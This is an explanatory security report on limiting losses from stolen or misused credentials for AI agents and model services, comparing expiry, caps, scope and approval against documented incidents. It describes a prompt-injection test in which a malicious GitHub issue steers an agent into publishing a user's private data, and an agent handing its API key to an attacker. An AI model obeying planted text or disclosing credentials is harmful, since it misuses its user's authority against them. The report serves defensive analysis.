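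The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from the company, and couldn't indicate which it was using for each file. The company first let programs choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so it could not have passed one to the compiler.

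An agent gets its authority from its user, but it also reads text from strangers, and the model receives the user's instructions and the strangers' text as one stream of input. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat planted instructions as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority.

An attacker can misuse an agent's access with only a malicious GitHub issue, a bug report that anyone can post. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes a test in which the user only asked an agent running Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues in a public repository that the researchers had set up. The agent then published private data in a pull request, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. Every call used the user's own valid access. The GitHub tool server worked as designed, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't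 solve the problem by changing the server.

A shorter lifetime wouldn't have prevented this. The formula for the usable window assumes a thief who has to use a token before it expires, but this attacker doesn't need to hurry. A planted issue can sit unread for months, and the agent will have a valid token when it reads it. The attack needs only a few calls, so it could easily finish within five minutes, and if it doesn't, the agent's program can get another token.

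Holder binding wouldn't have prevented the attack either, because the agent's program has the private key and signs a call to publish private data just as it signs any other. A broker that adds the credential to every request would add it to this one too. A limit on the number of uses wouldn't help much, since the attack needs no more calls than an ordinary task.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack. The agent might still have followed the instructions, but GitHub would have blocked it from reading the private repositories or opening the pull request. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Issuing a token for each task would reduce these excess permissions, but some tasks need both private and public access,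 such as copying a bug fix from a private repository to a public one.

Invariant Labs recommends letting an agent use only one repository per session, and sells a product that enforces this rule. The rule would have stopped the attack as soon as the agent tried to access a private repository, but it would also block the bug fix.

Requiring approval for each action can protect a task that needs broad access, but only if users look at what they approve. The agent software in the test asked users to confirm each call by default, though Invariant Labs says many choose "Always Allow". Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of prompts suggests that they get into the habit of agreeing, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests get through, because most requests are legitimate.

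People may review approval requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. An owner could let the agent read freely and require approval only for calls that change something or send information out. In Invariant Labs' test, the user would then have seen one important prompt, for the pull request. The rule would need to cover every way of sending information out, including a web request with private data hidden in the address.

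The approval prompt also has to show the text the agent is about to send. Otherwise, a new pull request on a public repository looks routine even if it contains a salary. SUDP's description identifies the text by its hash, which a person can't interpret, so the prompt would need to include the text as well.

Software can do some of this checking. GitHub (2025) added a scan for secrets to its tool server's calls involving public repositories. The scan could catch a token in a pull request but not a salary, which doesn't look like a credential. Surapani and colleagues propose that a separate program check every tool call, including whether the text that prompted it was allowed to request the action. A request to summarise issues would then not justify a pull request suggested by a stranger's issue. It is hard to tell which text led a model to make a particular call, and Surapani and colleagues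 consider enforcement while the agent runs one of the main unsolved problems.

### Which defences work against which losses

The table compares the defences against each way of losing control of a credential, assuming that the stolen or misused credential can't be used to get others and that the broker runs where the attacker can't control it.

| Defence | Someone copies the credential | An attacker runs code on the agent's machine | Planted text steers the agent |
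|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Helps, because the copy soon stops working, though a fast thief may use it first | Helps only after the owner removes the attacker, who can take each new token until then | Doesn't help, because the agent has a valid token when it reads the text |
| Use limit | Helps, because a used single-use token is worthless and a cap limits repeated use | Helps only if the cap covers all the agent's tokens together | Helps a little, because it limits repeated actions but one may be enough |
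| Narrow scope | Helps, because the thief can do less | Helps, because the attacker can do less | Helps, because the service refuses calls outside the scope |
| Holder binding | Helps a lot, because the thief lacks the private key | Helps only if the attacker can't copy the key, and then mainly after the attacker's code stops running | Doesn't help, because the agent's program signs the call |
| Broker that accepts every request | Helps a lot, because the agent has no credential to leak | Helps partly, because the attacker can use the credential through the broker but can't take it away | Doesn't help, because the broker makes the call as usual |
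| Broker that needs approval for each action | Helps a lot, because the agent has no credential to leak | Helps, because the attacker can do only what the user approves | Helps if the user notices that the action is wrong |

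## Real leaks and what shorter credentials would have changed

Several recent thefts are documented in enough detail to estimate what the thief would have gained if the credential had lasted an hour, had a cap or allowed less. These estimates are inferences that assume the thief would otherwise have behaved the same way, and most also assume a steady rate of use.

### The key taken from METR

In March 2026, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, was running agents on a rented Amazon server in a personal account. The researcher controlled them through a web dashboard, mostly written by an AI, that was on the public internet behind a Google login. A flaw switched off the login check without warning, so anyone could use the dashboard for several days.

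METR (2026) suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its model-provider key, and the agent gave it to them. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server, so they could still log in remotely even if METR fixed the dashboard. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access.

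The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, describes the $600,000 as commercial value rather than a direct loss. The free credits also help explain why the theft lasted so long, since METR received no bill that could have alerted its staff. The staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and to spurious error messages from their own experiments.

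Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 is about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour.

| What could have been different | Working | Inferred value of the thief's use |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, which the attacker copies once | 1 hour × $1,190 | At most $1,190 |
| One-hour tokens, and the attacker keeps access to the server | 504 hours × $1,190 | About $600,000 |
| API key with a cap of $500 a day | 21 days × $500 | At most $10,500 |
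| API key with a total cap of $5,000 | Reached after 4.2 hours | At most $5,000 |

The second row is closer to what happened than the first. The attacker had the SSH key, and METR's account suggests the server was still running when staff traced the theft to it. A short script could therefore have collected a new token every hour until then.

A spending cap would have worked even if the attacker kept access to the server, as long as the attacker couldn't change the cap. But METR says that keys of this kind didn't support spending limits at the time, so it would have had to enforce one itself, for example with a broker on another machine that held the key and added up the cost of each call. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. An alert at $500 a day would have gone off about 25 minutes into the theft, though staff used to large experiments might have ignored it.

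The key's scope limited the damage because it gave access only to models that were already public. METR kept its keys for unreleased models behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

Workload identity federation might have prevented the theft. A trust rule written for METR's own servers would have refused a token to the researcher's personal server, so there would have been no key there for an agent to reveal. This is also an inference, and the option was new. Anthropic opened federation to all its customers three months after the theft, and METR hasn't named the developer whose key it lost.

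### Stolen access for resale

Thieves also sell access to models. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a trade in which some criminals steal credentials and others pool them behind a storefront. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in individual cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

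One reseller, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) reports that Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs.

The thief made the 500,000 calls at a rate of at least 62,500 an hour. If the thief had instead stolen a single one-hour token at a random moment and needed a minute to start using it, the expected usable window would have been 29 minutes, enough for about 30,000 calls, or 6% of the total. If the $1 million came entirely from those 500,000 calls, each call cost about $2, and the calls made in 29 minutes would have cost the victim about $60,000. A $1,000 spending cap would have stopped the thief after 500 calls, or about half a minute at that rate.

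Expiry might hurt resellers more than these figures suggest. A reseller who promises a month of access would have to replace a one-hour token every hour. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, notes that Jet Night has announced outages to its customers, and that Google thinks these happen when victims revoke their keys.

Heaton also describes an experiment at Stony Brook University, where researchers hid working keys in 300 decoy software packages on eight public registries. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after the researchers published it. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks before someone spent the whole balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves checked these keys, sold them and held them until a buyer wanted them. A token that lasted an hour, or even a week, would probably have expired before the buyer used it.

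Thieves seem to know that old keys lose value. Amazon ran decoy AI services in October and early November 2026 and recorded requests from criminals' AI agents. The requests included the agents' notes. The agents graded each stolen key by whether it worked and what it could reach, and gave lower grades to any that had been public for more than 30 days.

Expiry limits the damage much less when a thief uses stolen access to get more credentials, as attackers did in several of Google's cases, according to The Hacker News. Some used an employee's stolen login to generate new access keys. Others used an account that could create tokens to get temporary credentials for more powerful accounts, then copied passwords and keys from the victims' secret stores.

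Attackers who can create new credentials can also get around spending caps. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts while watching the victim's billing page to see what each one had cost. If every account came with its own $1,000 cap, an attacker could spend $20,000 by using 20 of them. A $1,000 cap on the whole project would hold the total to that amount, as long as the attacker couldn't raise it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that attackers with privileged developer accounts can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts.

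Narrower permissions would probably have made the most difference in these cases. Sugue reports that in several of them, the victim had never turned on the AI services that the thief used. If the stolen credentials had lacked permission to turn on new services, those thieves would have had no models to resell, however long the credentials lasted, unless they found another credential with that permission.

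A small customer can limit its losses more tightly, because its normal spending is low enough to allow a low spending cap. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month with Google. A thief used the team's stolen key to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour.

If the thief had copied a one-hour token once, the team would have lost at most about $1,700. A $360 spending cap, twice the team's normal monthly bill, would have stopped the thief in about 13 minutes and prevented more than 99% of the loss. The team would hardly have noticed the cap, but METR's staff might often have run into one.

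A key's scope can also grow after its owner issues it. According to KPMG, a default setting at Google could let old keys for services such as Maps also use AI models, and customers had often left those keys in public view. If the team's key was one of these, Google could have prevented the thief's model charges by keeping the key limited to its original service.

### Tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to customers' other software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift stored OAuth tokens for these connections so that customers didn't have to log in again.

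According to Okta, which sells identity software, attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and from there they reached Drift's systems on AWS and copied the tokens. They used the tokens to take data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. More than 700 organisations were exposed.

Okta argues that the main weakness was the long life of the tokens, many of which Drift's customers had authorised months earlier. Whether a one-hour access token would have helped depends on whether the attackers also took refresh tokens. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* reports Salesloft's statement that the attackers obtained both access and refresh tokens, and Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) gives the same account.

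A thief with a refresh token can get around a one-hour limit on access tokens by requesting a new one every hour, which takes about 240 requests per customer over ten days. Shortening only the life of the access tokens would therefore have changed almost nothing.

If the attackers had copied only access tokens, and each had lasted an hour, they would have had to raid all 700 organisations within that hour, or about one every five seconds. Software can do that by working on many at once, but the real campaign took at least ten days, so the attackers would probably have reached fewer victims. However, Drift needed to store a longer-lasting credential because it had to reach Salesforce when no customer was present.

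The refresh tokens could have had their own expiry date. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, dates the attackers' access to Salesloft's development platform to between March and June. If they had copied the tokens by 30 June, a 30-day limit would have made every copy useless by 8 August, 39 days later. But according to Okta, the attackers stole the tokens after moving on to AWS, which could have been later. Tokens copied on 7 August could have had almost 30 days left. The limit would also have required every customer to give a new approval every month.

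Replacing refresh tokens at every use, which can reveal that a thief has a copy, might have worked better. If Drift refreshed its tokens every hour and the attackers could no longer read its token store, they would have had at most two hours of access at each customer instead of up to ten days.

A use cap would have had to count records rather than calls, because one call can return many records. Suppose a customer had 200,000 support cases, and Salesforce let Drift read 2,000 records a day. In ten days, the thief could have taken 20,000, or 10%. The real loss might have been much worse than 10%, because the thief was looking for credentials. By searching for the letters that begin every AWS key, the thief could have found them while reading very few records.

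Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that the attackers were looking for AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists the records they copied: support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities. Support cases are likely to contain secrets, since people paste settings and error messages into them when they ask for help. A token that couldn't read support cases might have kept many of those secrets from the attackers, though some customers may have wanted Drift to read those cases.

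Short lifetimes would have helped most with the secrets inside the stolen records. An AWS key that someone pasted into a support case in May could still have worked in August, but a one-hour credential would have expired about three months before the thief read it. It would have been useless even though the thief had long-lived access to Salesforce.

Customers had little chance to react during the theft. Salesloft issued its first notice on 20 August, two days after the known thefts ended. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. In a 28 August update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as potentially compromised.

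### A short-lived token that lasted long enough

TanStack is a popular collection of JavaScript libraries, and its build system used to need a long-lived token to publish its packages to npm. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the project had already switched to trusted publishing, as security engineers recommend, so that there would be no such token to steal. In trusted publishing, a form of workload identity federation, npm accepts a short-lived identity token that GitHub issues to the project's release workflow.

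An attacker got around this on 11 May 2026 in four steps:

1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository and opened a pull request from the copy. This triggered a workflow that ran the attacker's code with some of the main project's privileges.
2. That code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs.
3. When TanStack's maintainers next merged ordinary changes, the release workflow started and loaded the poisoned files.
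4. The malicious code read the identity token from the memory of the machine running the release, and used it to publish packages as TanStack.

In *Postmortem*, TanStack's own account, Linsley (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, and that nobody stole an npm token. Security Boulevard (2026) gives the publishing window as 6 minutes 35 seconds, an average of one version every 4.7 seconds.

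A one-hour token would have lasted nine times as long as the attacker needed. At the average rate, a two-minute token would have allowed about 25 versions. It might have allowed more, because Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* records that each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart, so the attacker may have reached most of the 42 packages early in the window. Code running inside the job could also have requested another identity token from GitHub when the first one expired.

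The short lifetime probably limited the attack in one way. The attacker's ability to publish depended on a job that soon finished, whereas a stolen long-lived token would have worked until TanStack revoked it. In the Trivy attack, the attackers published a malicious version with credentials that still worked 18 days after the company behind Trivy had begun replacing them.

A use limit could have halved the number of malicious versions to 42 if npm had accepted only one new version of each package from each release. But those 42 would still have reached everyone who installed the latest version of any of the packages.

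A narrower scope could have limited the damage more. InfoQ (2026) notes that a compromised workflow can obtain credentials to publish every package tied to its repository. If the maintainers' changes had affected only three packages and the token had been limited to those three, the attacker could have published six malicious versions instead of 84. The estimate assumes that something outside the workflow chose the three packages, since the malicious code could have altered a list that the workflow wrote.

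When the token was issued also mattered. The attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the malicious code already had a token. If publishing had been a separate job that started only after the tests passed, and only that job could get a token, this attack would probably have published nothing. A more careful attacker would have made sure the tests passed. devtake reports that TanStack considered the broken tests lucky.

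TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outside researchers. By then the token no longer mattered much. npm's rules prevented TanStack from removing the malicious versions immediately because other packages depended on them, so the malicious versions stayed available for hours. GitHub has since proposed a review period before new packages become public, similar to the delay Railway added before deleting data.

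The malicious packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Borecraft (2026) reports that the wider attack had reached at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions by the next day, though trackers' counts differed. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* cites advice from the security company Socket that anyone who had installed a malicious version should replace all their secrets immediately, starting with their npm tokens. The publishing token was useful for less than seven minutes, but it let the attacker collect credentials that could last for years.

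Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got into its GitHub environment but not into its customers' production systems. The credentials the attackers could reach on GitHub probably didn't give access to those systems. If so, limits on what the credentials could access contained the damage, though their lifetime had not.

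A thief can also use a token before it expires without running any code on the victim's machine. In one of Google's cases, a fake sign-up page asked people to visit the real website of an AI service, copy a block of text and paste it into the sign-up page. The text contained an access token, which went to the thief while it was still valid, and the victim had no reason to cancel it. In a case that Microsoft reported and Heaton describes, an AI agent went from searching for a secret to copying data out of the victim's store of keys in five minutes. If that secret had been a one-hour token that leaked at a random moment in its lifetime, it would have had at least five minutes left 92% of the time.

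### How much these cases can prove

These few cases are not a random sample. Duggan points out that Google gives no total for incidents, victims or losses, so its figures describe the large cases it chose to publish. A typical theft may be much smaller.

Most of the details come from the victims or from companies that sell protection. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes after their comments. Okta and Unit 42 both recommend products of their own. Kenney and colleagues separate incident disclosures from vendors' measurements and from peer-reviewed research, because each can support different claims. A disclosure can show that a company detected a break-in and treated its credentials as exposed, without showing that a thief used all of them. The figure of 700 organisations in the Drift case should be read this way. Some disclosures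 don't include enough detail to estimate anything. For example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder took cloud and cluster credentials in July 2026, but not what types they were.

The selection of cases probably makes short lifetimes look less useful than they are. If a token expires in a log before a thief finds it, the owner has nothing to report and may never learn about the leak. If 100 one-hour tokens leak and a thief uses one in time, only that one appears in published accounts, where it looks like evidence that expiry fails. TanStack's case shows that an attacker can use a short-lived token before it expires, but not how often that happens.

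The estimates also assume that thieves wouldn't adapt. A thief who expected tokens to last an hour would write software to use them sooner, and one who expected spending caps might steal data instead. These changes would make the real savings smaller than estimated.

A controlled comparison would avoid most of these problems, but nobody appears to have published one that measures losses by credential lifetime. Demir and colleagues tracked exposed keys but didn't measure what thieves did with them. Clutch tested hourly rotation but leaked every replacement credential too.

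The Stony Brook experiment comes closest, though it compared the keys' scopes instead of their lifetimes. Thieves drained AI keys with unrestricted permissions but none with restricted permissions. Heaton doesn't give the number of keys in each group, so chance may explain some of the difference. Thieves may also have tested the restricted keys and rejected them as hard to sell, in which case the restrictions would still have protected the owners.

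Researchers could measure the effect of lifetime by leaking AI keys that differ only in expiry time, each one once and in the same kinds of places, and comparing how much thieves spend with them. They would also need to leak some keys through malicious code that stays on a decoy machine. Otherwise, the experiment would test only thieves who hold a copy of a key, and short lifetimes are most likely to work against those thieves.
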